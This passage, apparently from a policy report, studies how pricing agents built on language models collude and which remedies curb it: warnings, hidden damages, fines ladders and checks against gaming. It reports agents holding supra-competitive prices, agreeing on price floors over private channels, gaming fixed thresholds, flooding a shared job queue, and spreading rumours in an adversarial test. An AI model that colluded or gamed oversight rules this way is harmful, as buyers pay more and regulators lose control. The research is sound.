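The last column uses the earlier formula. With four sellers, for example, the formula gives (35.5 − 20.1) ÷ (35.5 − 8.2), or 0.56. Sellers in a larger group need more patience because each gets a smaller share of the monopoly profit and can take customers from more rivals by undercutting them.

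Buyers benefit from extra sellers mainly if the sellers compete. Going from two sellers to four raises buyers' surplus from 71.5 to 102.0 under competition, but only from 32.7 to 36.0 under full collusion.

A threshold of 0.56 is still easy to meet for sellers with a δ of 0.95. Even with 50 sellers, the threshold would be only about 0.92. So retaliation could in theory hold up the monopoly price in quite a crowded market, as long as sellers notice price cuts quickly. (Four sellers could tolerate a delay of 11 rounds, compared with 18 for two.)

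A large group has more difficulty reaching the high price in the first place. Martinez Martinez and Normann distinguish between extra players making cooperation harder to sustain and making players less likely to choose it from the available equilibria. The second effect matters more for patient sellers. A seller that raises its price alone loses 47 percent of its profit when it has one competitor (going from 1.47 to 1.93) and 77 percent when it has three (going from 1.33 to 2.05).

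### Experiments with people

In laboratory experiments, a few extra sellers greatly reduce collusion. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviews earlier experiments and reports new ones with two to five sellers. Each seller chose how much to produce, and the total determined the price. Pairs colluded to some extent, groups of three produced about the competitive quantity, and groups of four or five never colluded. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) reviews such experiments and adds two more. It reports that tacit collusion falls as the number of sellers rises from two to three and from three to four, whether they choose prices or quantities.

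Pricing agents play many more rounds than people usually do in a laboratory, so long experiments are a more useful comparison. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth had people play for 1,200 rounds, pairs became collusive over time, but no group of four became permanently collusive.

This protection depends on sellers not talking to each other. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, found that communication raised profits for any number of sellers. Anthropic's agents agreed on price floors in groups of three to eight once they had a private channel.

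The number of sellers may also matter less than the payoffs, which usually change when a seller joins a market. In *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) separated the effect of group size from that of payoffs by making each seller's profit depend on its rivals' average output instead of their total output. The gains from colluding and from cheating were then the same for two, three and four sellers, and group size had no effect on average output or profit. They conclude that competition policy should consider incentives to collude as well as concentration.

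The Friedman index measures sellers' incentives to collude by dividing the gain from colluding by the further gain from cheating. In the logit market, it is about 1.5 with two sellers and 0.8 with four. Authorities that count sellers are therefore using a rough substitute for an index they could try to estimate directly.

### Language models in larger markets

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two to five language-model agents in the logit market. Each agent ran on a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and was told to maximise profit at a δ of 0.95. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5 percent of one another for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds if that never happened. There were ten runs for each number of sellers.

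Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the benchmark for two sellers. Extra sellers lower the benchmark, so this comparison makes larger markets look more competitive than they were. The table also shows how prices compare with each market's own benchmark.

| Sellers | Average rounds to settle | Price | Above 1.47 | Above own benchmark | Collusion index, on prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
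| 2 | 195 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 208 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 542 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | Did not settle | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

Three agents charged the full monopoly price for a three-seller market. Buyers' surplus at these prices is about 42 with two sellers and 35 with three, so the third seller left buyers worse off even though they had another product to choose from. Prices fell with a fourth and a fifth seller, but not to the competitive level. The figure for five sellers is on the low side because it is the lowest price any of them charged in the last round.

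In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), five GPT-4 agents acted as firms choosing how much to produce, with market shares from 35 percent down to 5 percent. Average prices in the three runs were 12 to 32 percent above the competitive level. The four larger firms restricted their output. The smallest produced more than its competitive quantity and had the largest proportional gain in profit, earning more than double the competitive level.

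The rule that four sellers are too many to collude is based on how people behave: groups of four or five did not collude in comparable games. It can't safely be applied to language models. An authority that relied on it would overlook markets in which agents can still keep prices high.

Deshpande and Jacobson then replaced the largest firms' agents with simple programs that choose the most profitable output, assuming that rivals will repeat their last output. Replacing the largest firm's agent lowered prices, and replacing those of the two largest, which together held 60 percent of the market, brought prices close to the competitive level. Each version had only three runs. If the result holds, an authority might regulate the pricing software of only a few dominant firms, which would be much cheaper than adding competitors of equal size.

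### Mergers and new sellers

Merger control can keep a market from becoming more concentrated. Suppose two of the four logit sellers merge and keep both products. Without collusion, the merged firm charges 1.43 for each product, its two rivals charge 1.35, and buyers' surplus falls from 102.0 to 96.7. Full collusion among the four original sellers would reduce that surplus by 66 from 102.0, so a merger's effect on later collusion could matter far more than its immediate effect on prices.

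That later effect differs between the firms. The merged firm would keep to the monopoly price at any δ above about 0.32, but the two small firms would need 0.60, slightly more than before the merger. They would lose less from a return to competition, because competition against a merged rival is milder. If the small firms merged as well, leaving two equal firms, both would need only about 0.38. The second merger would therefore be more dangerous than the first, and an authority that had approved the first would need to judge the second separately.

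Keppo and colleagues suggest that merger reviewers also ask whether a deal would give competing agents the same objectives, for instance because one owner would set the same long-term goal for both. But merger control doesn't address markets that have always had few sellers, such as a town with two petrol stations, or separate firms that adopt the same software.

New sellers could help in such places, though high prices may not attract them. If two sellers charge 1.93, a newcomer's profit depends on how they react:

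| Response to the newcomer | Newcomer's profit per round |
|---|---|
| Both stay at 1.93 while it charges 1.59 | 34 |
| All three settle on the monopoly price of 2.00 | 25 |
| All three compete at 1.37 | 12 |

If being in the market costs the newcomer 20 a round, it will enter only if it expects the existing sellers not to compete. Sellers whose agents can cut prices within minutes can charge 1.93 until a rival enters, so a newcomer can infer little from today's price about what it will earn. If it does enter and all three sellers collude, buyers gain only about 2 a round.

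Entry is more dependable if it costs less than 12 a round, because the newcomer can then survive full competition. A marketplace could reduce the cost by letting new sellers bring their customer ratings from other sites. A legislature could limit contracts that tie suppliers or customers to existing sellers. Even then, the newcomer's agent may learn to match the others, so an authority should check prices after entry as well as the number of sellers.

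### Pairing different kinds of agent

Sellers may also find it harder to collude if their agents differ. Keppo and colleagues tested several pairings of agents in the two-seller market, running each pairing ten times.

| The two sellers | Average price | Collusion index, on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient language-model agents | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion one | 1.78 | 0.67 |
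| A patient agent and one that values only the current round | 1.62 | 0.32 |
| An agent that sees its rival's prices and one that does not | 1.58 | 0.23 |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 0.07 |
| Two agents that value only the current round | 1.47 | 0.00 |

Prices never settled in the two markets with a Q-learning program, so those rows show the lower of the two prices in the last round. The language model tried to hold its price steady, according to its written reasoning, but the Q-learning program kept jumping between prices, and the language model eventually lowered its price too. The difference in model size had almost no effect. The larger model set a steady price early on, and the smaller one gradually followed it.

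Firms have reason to remove the more helpful differences between agents. In one typical run, the patient agent settled at a price of about 1.65 and the short-sighted one at about 1.60, earning about 26 and 30 a round respectively. Two patient agents pricing at 1.80 earn about 33 each. A firm that noticed this would want to make its agent more patient, and a firm whose agent could not see rivals' prices could buy the data.

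The results look less reassuring with a newer model. When Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. Unequal patience lowered the price to 2.00 and unequal data lowered it to 2.09, so buyers still paid more than a monopolist would charge. Two sellers earn about 24 each at a price of 2.31, compared with 33 at 2.00. The difference in patience therefore helped sellers as well as buyers, because 2.31 was too high even for the sellers' own profits.

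### Four models in eleven combinations

Lee tested models from different providers rather than different types of program. The four-seller market used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a Flash model from DeepSeek. These were each provider's cheapest models, with reasoning at its lowest setting, so the results may not hold for stronger ones. Every agent had the same instruction to maximise long-run profit, saw the last 20 rounds of prices, and could not send messages.

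Lee ran four markets with a single model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with all four models, each 20 times for 200 rounds. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds, with surplus scaled to 100 potential buyers. For comparison, buyers' surplus is 102 under competition and 36 under monopoly.

| Models in the market | Collusion index, on profits | Average price | Buyers' surplus | Runs in which prices settled |
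|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 50 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 24 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 86 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 29 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 35 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 57 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 46 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 81 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 92 | 3 |
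| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 96 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 98 | 5 |

Sellers in the GPT-only markets made none of the extra profit a monopoly would bring, but the markets were not competitive. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly price, where both sellers and buyers lose. An authority that looked only at profits would have found nothing wrong with a market in which buyers were worse off than under a monopoly.

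Mixing models had no reliable effect on collusion. The profit index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pairing Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek produced more collusion than the average of the two models' single-model markets, and pairing Claude with DeepSeek produced less. These differences are only suggestive, since none is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. There is somewhat stronger evidence that the market with all four models was less collusive than the average single-model market.

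Buyers' surplus averages 72 in mixed markets and 47 in the others, but most of that gap comes from GPT. Without the markets that contain it, the averages are 58 and 53. GPT's drifting prices kept markets from settling and often pulled market prices down, but its owners earned less than their rivals in every pairing. They would therefore have good reason to switch to another model, and buyers would then lose the benefit.

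Opening prices explain much of the rest. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both lowered their prices during the first 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing them, so prices tended to settle higher in markets with Gemini. In four of the Gemini-only runs, prices settled at the opening price of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half of its competitive profit.

Expected retaliation does not explain these prices well. After round 30, Gemini agents cut their price in the round after a rival undercut them only 22 percent of the time, and Claude agents 18 percent. When sellers all charge the monopoly price, one that dropped to 1.61 would earn about three-quarters more until the others responded. Many of these agents seem to have stopped looking for better prices too early, so an agent that kept looking might profit by undercutting them. However, they might respond more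 strongly to a large cut than to the small ones that Lee mostly observed.

### Who raises the price and who profits

When Gemini and DeepSeek sellers shared a market, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. By charging six cents less, the DeepSeek sellers attracted enough customers to earn 18.6 a round, while the Gemini sellers earned 15.2. DeepSeek sellers earned only 11.0 in markets with no other model, so they gained from the high price that the Gemini sellers set.

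The same pattern held across the pairings, with DeepSeek earning more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. With all four in one market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, and Gemini still earned the least of the three models that collude.

Economists call this price leadership. Lee points to a model from 1983 in which some sellers keep the price up by selling less, while others accept that price and sell as much as they like. The second group does better because they get the higher price without cutting their own sales. The smallest firm in Deshpande and Jacobson's market profited in the same way.

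A court may therefore find that the seller that led prices up gained least and that the one that gained most never raised a price. If damages are based on each seller's own overcharge, the court doesn't have to work out who led, and every seller has less to gain from the high price. At the average prices in the Gemini and DeepSeek market, each Gemini seller would owe about 10.2 a round and each DeepSeek seller about 11.5. However, such a rule would also penalize a newcomer that simply charged the going rate, as Posner objects.

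### Why the studies disagree about diversity

The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Keppo and colleagues found that diversity breaks collusion when the agents work in different ways or have different goals, but not when they are language models of different sizes. Lee's four brands are closer to the second case, since they are all language models with the same instructions and the same view of the market. In both studies, prices failed to settle when one participant kept changing its price. That participant was a Q-learning program in one study and GPT-5 nano in the other.

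*Institutional AI* reports a similar result from a different game, in which two firms chose quantities of two products and could collude by each taking one product. On a scale of collusion from 1 to 4, pairs running the same model averaged 2.98 and pairs running models from different providers averaged 3.22. The scale measures how far the firms divided the market between them, so it isn't directly comparable with a price index. Each firm also had only one rival to understand, whereas the market in which Lee found the clearest fall in collusion had four different models, so every seller faced three unfamiliar rivals.

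Using different kinds of learning program is no guarantee against collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reports that unequal pricing technology can increase collusion among Q-learning programs.

Keppo and colleagues also suggest that collusion may need similar algorithms, citing German petrol stations, where margins in two-station markets rose only if both stations had adopted pricing software. The data do not settle this, because they do not show whether the two stations in a market used the same software.

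### Rules about shared vendors

A legislature might limit how many competing sellers one vendor or model may supply. Lee's results show that such a limit could hurt buyers even as it made the mix of models more diverse. If four sellers used Claude and a rule made two of them switch to Gemini, buyers' surplus would fall from 50 to 35, slightly below its level under a monopoly.

Counting vendors can mislead in other ways. Two vendors may build on the same model, and Bichler and colleagues found that the same model can price very differently depending on what each vendor shows it. Testing every combination of models in advance would be laborious, because four models can fill a four-seller market in 35 ways, of which Lee tested 11, and ten can fill it in 715.

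It can still be risky for one vendor to supply a whole market. The vendor may pool its clients' data, as RealPage did, or tune their agents together, and a single flawed update could raise prices in many towns at once. But an authority then has only one product to test, and if that product prices competitively, forcing sellers to use others could harm buyers. A limit on shared vendors therefore makes more sense for products that have performed badly, or that nobody outside the vendor can test, than as a general rule.

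Authorities would also need to know which model sets prices for which seller, and when that model changes. In Lee's markets with Gemini and GPT, the profit index averaged 0.05 in the ten runs on the first day and 0.65 in the ten runs on the next, with identical settings. The jump could have been chance, or a provider may have changed its model overnight. If vendors had to log the model version behind each price, an authority that saw such a jump in a real market could at least check whether a model had changed.

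## Trials that compared the remedies, and how to check that one worked

Most experiments test one remedy at a time, on different models and in different markets, so nobody can rank the remedies from their results. Two trials from 2026 compared several remedies directly.

### Three remedies in one market

Garra tried one remedy of each kind in the two-seller market, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the two prompts from Fish and colleagues. Each combination of prompt and remedy had seven runs of 300 rounds.

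The first remedy was a warning in the agents' instructions that an antitrust regulator monitored the market and that "sustained supra-competitive pricing patterns may trigger intervention or penalties", though no penalty ever followed.

The second changed the payoffs. Following Harrington's model, a program deducted damages that grew with the overcharge. For a seller that charges p and sells q units, the calculation each round is

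φ = 0.02 + 0.8 × max(0, z̄ − 0.2) + 0.5 × (rise in z since the last round)

X = 0.9 × (last round's X) + 0.15 × max(0, p − 1.473) × q

profit the agent sees = actual profit − φ × X

Here z is the market's collusion index on prices, and z̄ is its average over the last 25 rounds. φ is the chance of detection, which cannot exceed 1 and is zero for the first 24 rounds. X is the seller's running total of past overcharges, a tenth of which is dropped each round. If both sellers hold the monopoly price, φ settles at 0.66 and X at 24.7, so each seller loses 16.3 a round, more than the 11.5 it gains from colluding. Garra did not tell the agents about the deduction. They saw only lower profits, and their notes contain no clear sign that they suspected a regulator.

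The third remedy added a seller, a simple program that each round picked a random price between 1.43 and 1.52, close to the old competitive benchmark.

The table shows average prices over the last 50 rounds, with the collusion index on prices in brackets.

| Remedy | Profit prompt | Runs above benchmark | Undercutting prompt | Runs above benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 (0.57) | 7 of 7 | 1.40 (−0.17) | 2 of 7 |
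| Warning | 1.58 (0.24) | 6 of 7 | 1.45 (−0.04) | 4 of 7 |
| Hidden damages | 1.51 (0.08) | 3 of 7 | 1.43 (−0.09) | 2 of 7 |
| Third seller | 1.33 (−0.37) | 0 of 7 | 1.29 (−0.57) | 0 of 7 |

With the profit prompt, the warning removed more than half of the overcharge, and the damages removed most of it. With the undercutting prompt, there was no overcharge, and average prices rose slightly under both remedies. The increase may be chance, but a warning could also make an agent less likely to price aggressively.

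Seven runs is a small sample, and Garra's significance tests compare the two prompts under each remedy, not one remedy with another. The comparison group, the seven runs in the table with the profit prompt and no remedy, may also have been unusually collusive. All seven ended above the benchmark, but only nine of Garra's other 14 runs with that prompt and no remedy did. Those 14 differed only in the currency units of the prices, which had no significant effect. If the seven were high by chance, every remedy looks more effective than it is.

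A real authority could not copy the damages directly, because the program knew the competitive and monopoly prices exactly and deducted the expected penalty every round instead of imposing an occasional fine. The penalty therefore resembles a tax on overcharges. The trial is fair evidence that language-model agents respond to a steady change in payoffs, but weaker evidence about fines imposed years later. Garra also chose the numbers in the formula as a reasonable calibration, without deriving them from theory or real enforcement.

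The random third seller produced the lowest prices, but its index is on a different scale. With it present, the competitive price for the two agents falls from 1.473 to 1.389, and the price that maximises their joint profit from 1.925 to 1.563. The agents charged about 6 cents less than the new competitive price. That gap gives an index of −0.37 on the new scale, but the same gap would give only −0.14 on the old one.

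Ordinary competition from an extra product accounts for about 8 cents of the 40-cent fall in the agents' price. Most of the rest probably came about because the new seller did not react to anything, so the agents could not draw it into matching a high price. A real entrant might well use its own pricing agent, and prices in Keppo and colleagues' three-agent markets reached the full monopoly level.

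### A written ban and a ladder of fines

The experimental paper *Institutional AI* reports a larger trial by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Two firms each made two products and chose how many units of each to produce, up to 100 in total. Each product's price was 100 minus half the number of units the two firms supplied. One firm could make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. Firms collude in this game by taking one product each.

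Each of the three conditions had 90 runs. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts banned coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting supply. The prompts also mentioned that someone might monitor the firms' decisions, but nothing enforced the ban.

In the third condition, one of the two programs described earlier monitored the market for four signs: firms changing output together, firms holding suspiciously similar outputs for many rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. The other imposed escalating sanctions, starting with a warning. If the signs persisted, the firm lost 35 percent of its profit for the round, then 75 percent, then all of it, with a minimum fine of $200. The final sanction suspended the firm from production for several rounds. Warnings expired, and two clean rounds could earn a firm credits towards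 a lower fine. Every round, each firm's prompt stated its own status, its rival's status and how to recover.

The main outcome was a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Monitored fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe runs | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
| Average tier, two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average tier, two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
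| Average tier, two Gemini 2.5 Flash firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

The ban improved results with Grok, changed almost nothing with Gemini and made results worse with GPT-5 Mini. The fines lowered the average tier for all three models and all three mixed pairs. If fines had no effect, the chance of six results in the same direction would be about 3 percent.

The firms mostly changed their behavior after a sanction, and the threat alone seldom made them comply from the start. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, with its first action coming around round 5 on average. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions, because it blocked 244 other requests to suspend a firm.

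The trial also combines two remedies, fines and advice. Every round, the notices gave firms a progress report and advised them to "diversify across commodities". No condition had the notices without the fines, so some of the improvement may come from clear and frequent advice. An authority would want to know how much, since advice is cheaper than fines.

### What happened to buyers?

The tier combines two measures, concentration and specialisation, each compared with its value under competition. It doesn't depend on prices. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares in a product, which is 0.5 if they sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. Specialisation is 0 if a firm makes equal amounts of both products and 1 if it makes only one. A run counts as severe if, for example, a firm's specialisation is more than 150 percent above the competitive level.

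Two of the four signs that trigger sanctions are these same measures. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also chose the size of the fines by screening for settings that reduced severe tiers, although they then collected new runs for the results. The trial therefore shows that firms specialise less when specialising costs them money. It does not show whether buyers gain, because each firm makes one of the products more cheaply and so has an innocent reason to specialise.

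The game is simple enough that we can calculate how different outcomes would affect buyers. "Units" lists the output of a product's lower-cost maker, then that of its higher-cost maker. Buyers' surplus covers both products.

| Outcome | Units | Price | Tier | Profit of each firm per round | Buyers' surplus per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 and 26.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 1,444 | 2,689 |
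| Each firm makes only its cheaper product | 60 and 0 | 70.0 | 4 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Lopsided but plentiful supply | 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 4 | 1,438 | 3,613 |
| Both firms cut output and keep their shares | 38.2 and 21.8 | 70.0 | 0 | 1,582 | 1,800 |

The tier correctly detects the collusion in the second row, which is the kind it is meant to detect. The third row is close to what Lin and colleagues often saw in the 2024 experiment that this trial tried to replicate. It counts as severe, even though buyers pay less than under competition and the firms earn slightly less. In the last row, buyers lose as much as in the second, but the tier is 0 because the firms' shares have not changed. A firm trying to avoid fines could move from the second row to the last without helping anyone.

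The paper reports profits but not prices or buyers' surplus. Profits averaged 79,829 a run without rules and 66,815 with fines. The fines themselves explain part of that fall, so the fall doesn't show that buyers paid less. The profits also don't show that the ungoverned firms overcharged. The paper gives their "profit excess" as 26.6, but this figure compares the profit from a whole run with the competitive profit from a single round. Competing firms would earn 79,829 in about 28 rounds. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, the ungoverned firms earned far less than competing firms would have. In that case they were probably producing too much, and buyers may have done well.

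The ladder may still be a good idea, since a program could apply the same graduated penalties in response to prices, using public records and giving agents a way back to good standing. The trial is evidence that such a system can change what agents do, but it doesn't show whether this version lowered customers' bills.

### An instruction that worked too well

Keppo and colleagues found that instructions can work, even with almost the same model as in the trial where the written ban failed. They told two patient GPT-5-mini agents in the two-seller pricing market to avoid collusion, without saying how, and the average price dropped from 2.31 to 1.04. When only one agent could see its rival's prices, the instruction lowered the price from 2.09 to 1.44. They ran each version five times.

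The two results may not conflict, because one ban applied to prices and the other to quantities, the bans were worded differently, and only Keppo and colleagues measured prices. The ban in the quantity game also included an instruction for each firm to maximise its own profit, and a firm that follows that instruction will favour the product it makes more cheaply.

At a price of 1.04, each seller earns about 2 a round, a tenth of what it would earn under competition, so a firm that noticed would delete the "don't collude" instruction. The agents seem to have taken it to mean that they should give up nearly all profit. Keppo and colleagues add that an authority would find it hard to verify such an instruction.

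### Remedies in a market where agents barter

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) adapted the ladder of fines to a different setting and compared it with six other remedies. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each made one good and had to trade for two others. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 programs that always cheated. They judged each remedy by how much the honest agents gained, which is a better measure than a score of how suspicious the market looks.

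| Remedy | Honest agents' total gain | Gain in the first 50 rounds, before the cheats arrived |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral party completes the trade | 1,556 | 359 |
| Agents drop partners who cheat | 1,352 | 339 |
| Ladder of warnings, fines and suspension | 1,288 | 318 |
| None, apart from free communication | 1,209 | 318 |
| Binding contracts | 1,130 | 271 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 | 283 |
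| Complaints to an adjudicator | 852 | 206 |
| Agents pay to punish one another | 685 | 189 |

The ladder raised the total by about 7 percent and left honest agents no worse off before the cheats arrived. Four remedies left honest agents worse off than having no remedy. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little, but the large losses are a useful warning.

The winning remedy would not work for pricing. It prevents trading partners from letting each other down, but when two sellers collude, buyers want them to let each other down by undercutting each other. A neutral party that prevented this would be running a cartel.

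### A checklist for judging a remedy

These trials suggest what to ask for before trusting a remedy, whether the evidence comes from a simulation or from a market where a rule is already in force.

| Check | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | The competitive price after the change | An index that still uses the old market's prices |
| Buyers | Prices, units sold and buyers' surplus | Only profits, or only a score of the firms' behaviour |
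| Robustness | Other instructions, newer models, and markets where prices are already high | One prompt, one model and few runs |
| Honest sellers | What the remedy costs sellers known to compete, including after their costs rise | No such sellers in the trial |
| Gaming | Agents that know the rule and try to profit from it | Prices or market shares bunched just inside a limit |

In a real market, nobody can calculate the new benchmark exactly, so an authority can introduce the remedy in some towns or product categories first and compare them with the rest. If it has copies of the sellers' programs, it can also look for signs of collusion that can be detected without a benchmark. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) maps how two programs would respond to every pair of prices. In the collusive equilibria it analyses, prices take a longer route back to their resting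 point after a disturbance, and fewer starting points lead there directly. In the paper's experiments with 1,800 pairs of trained programs, two of its measures tracked the collusion index more closely when the programs gave more weight to future profits.

Such signs help explain a high price but can mislead someone judging a remedy. In Garra's trial, agents with the profit prompt followed their rival's last price more closely under the hidden damages than without them (the coefficient b was 0.43, compared with 0.17), even though prices had fallen almost to the benchmark. Some of their notes described "stable coordination" around 1.47, the competitive price. An auditor who relied on either sign could have concluded that the remedy had failed. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) proposes testing whether agents enforce collusion, instead of screening outcomes or reading agents' reasoning.

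At Garra's average prices with the profit prompt, buyers' surplus would be about 48 a round without a remedy, 61 with the warning and 68 with the damages, compared with 71.5 under competition. The warning, which costs almost nothing, would recover over half of the buyers' loss. With the undercutting prompt, the warning would reduce buyers' surplus by about 5 a round, if the small price rise was real. The value of a warning therefore depends on how firms already instruct their agents.

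Averages can also hide what a remedy does. In Lee's DeepSeek-only markets, half of the runs settled at prices between 1.21 and 1.43 and the other half between 1.60 and 2.20, so no run settled at the average of 1.51. A trial should report how many runs end near the competitive price, near the monopoly price, above the monopoly price and below cost. It should count runs rather than rounds, because the later rounds of a run mostly repeat one another.

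To show that a remedy is robust, a trial should let prices settle at a high level before introducing it, and repeat the test whenever a provider replaces the model. The remedies in both main trials were in place from the start or soon after, but a real authority usually acts once prices are already high. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that language-model agents often kept colluding after the reward for it had ended, though its setting had no prices.

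Most trials contain no honest sellers, so they are easy to overlook. A researcher can add some by programming two sellers to give the best competitive response to each other. In the earlier case, competing sellers charge 1.74 because their unit cost has risen to 1.30. If the authority doesn't update its benchmark, each seller would lose about 5.5 of the 18.6 it earns per round, or 29 percent, under Garra's formula.

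A fair rule should also let a seller comply whatever its rivals do, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* recommends. Garra's damages nearly meet this standard, since a seller that charges 1.47 adds nothing to its stock of overcharges. The concentration measure in the ladder fails it because if one firm stops making a product, the other becomes its only supplier and looks like a monopolist.

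Resistance to gaming is the hardest check for a remedy to pass, and a trial can't test it if the agents don't know the rule. Garra's formula ignores an average index of up to 0.2, apart from a small background risk. Two sellers that worked out the formula would do best by charging about 1.65. Each would pay 2 a round in damages and keep 26.9, compared with 22.3 under competition, so they would still have a reason to collude. The agents in the trial settled at 1.51, perhaps because they never learned the formula. Similarly, the ladder treats a product's concentration as acceptable up to 0.65, which lets one firm hold 77 percent of the sales. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds may invite this sort of gaming.

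Ng and Shen show how to look for such gaps before a rule takes effect. They replaced the simple cheats in their best-performing market with language-model agents, and rewrote those agents' instructions six times to find a more damaging attack. The first version accidentally raised the honest agents' gains by 14 percent. Under the sixth, the language-model agents spread rumours that nobody could check and flooded the market with false offers, which cut the honest agents' gains by 13 percent. An authority could test a pricing rule in the same way by giving capable agents the rule's full text and checking for any profit they earn above the competitive level.

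## Harms other than high prices: shared resources and teams of agents

Unlike agents that set high prices, agents that exhaust a shared resource, fight over a task or neglect a safety problem often harm their own owners. Those owners then have a reason to adopt a remedy without waiting for a court or a legislature. Which remedy works depends on why the agents keep causing the harm.

### Flooding a job queue

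Anthropic's Frontier Red Team asked agents to manage job queues for a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic attributes failures like this to the similarity of agents that run on the same model. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. In the queue, though, incentives may matter more than similarity. If sending more requests has no downside for an agent and improves its chance of a slot, an agent that slows down loses jobs whatever the others do. Flooding the queue is then a Nash equilibrium, and a mix of different models would probably reach it too.

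Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, though it adds that success would depend on the agents' prompts, motives and willingness to collaborate. If the harmful outcome is an equilibrium, each agent would gain by breaking the agreement. A limit set by the system's operator is more dependable. Limiting each agent to one request per minute would cut traffic by a factor of 1,800, to about 1,300 requests, which is still 11 for every job accepted. Unlike a price cap, this limit requires no estimate of anyone's costs. It should apply to owners as well as agents, or an owner could evade it by running more agents.

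### Many copies making the same mistake

Agents can also waste a resource even when each would gain by acting differently. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents send jobs to two simulated servers, one of which had just recovered from a failure. In one test, nine agents each had one job left and one round to finish it. All saw a record of a successful request to the recovered server. That server could complete six jobs, and the other could complete two.

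All nine agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the recovered server, so it completed six jobs and the other server stood idle. This is not an equilibrium, because any one agent could have raised its chance of success from 6 in 9 to certainty by switching to the idle server.

If seven agents chose the recovered server and two chose the other, they would complete all eight possible jobs, and no agent would gain by switching. An agent at the recovered server would succeed with probability 6/7, against 2/3 if it moved. The good outcome therefore needs no enforcement once the agents reach it. They failed to reach it because they had identical prompts and could not see one another's choices. They also did not know how many agents remained, but giving two of the models that number made no difference on average.

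If each agent chose at random with the best possible odds, the agents would complete 7.4 jobs on average. To do better, they need something that distinguishes them. Ezaki and colleagues tried adding a number to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Number in the prompt | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
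|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 5.04 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| The same for all nine agents | 5.12 | 5.50 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Different for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 | 6.17 | 6.00 |

For both Sol and Gemini, each server's share of requests was almost the same in the last two rows. When the number was shared, however, whole groups of Sol agents moved together, and seven of the 24 groups sent most of their requests to the smaller server. Haiku ignored the numbers, but when given an explicit rule assigning each agent to a server by its number, it followed the rule and completed 7.46 jobs. An operator that knows both servers' capacities could assign the slots itself and get all eight jobs done.

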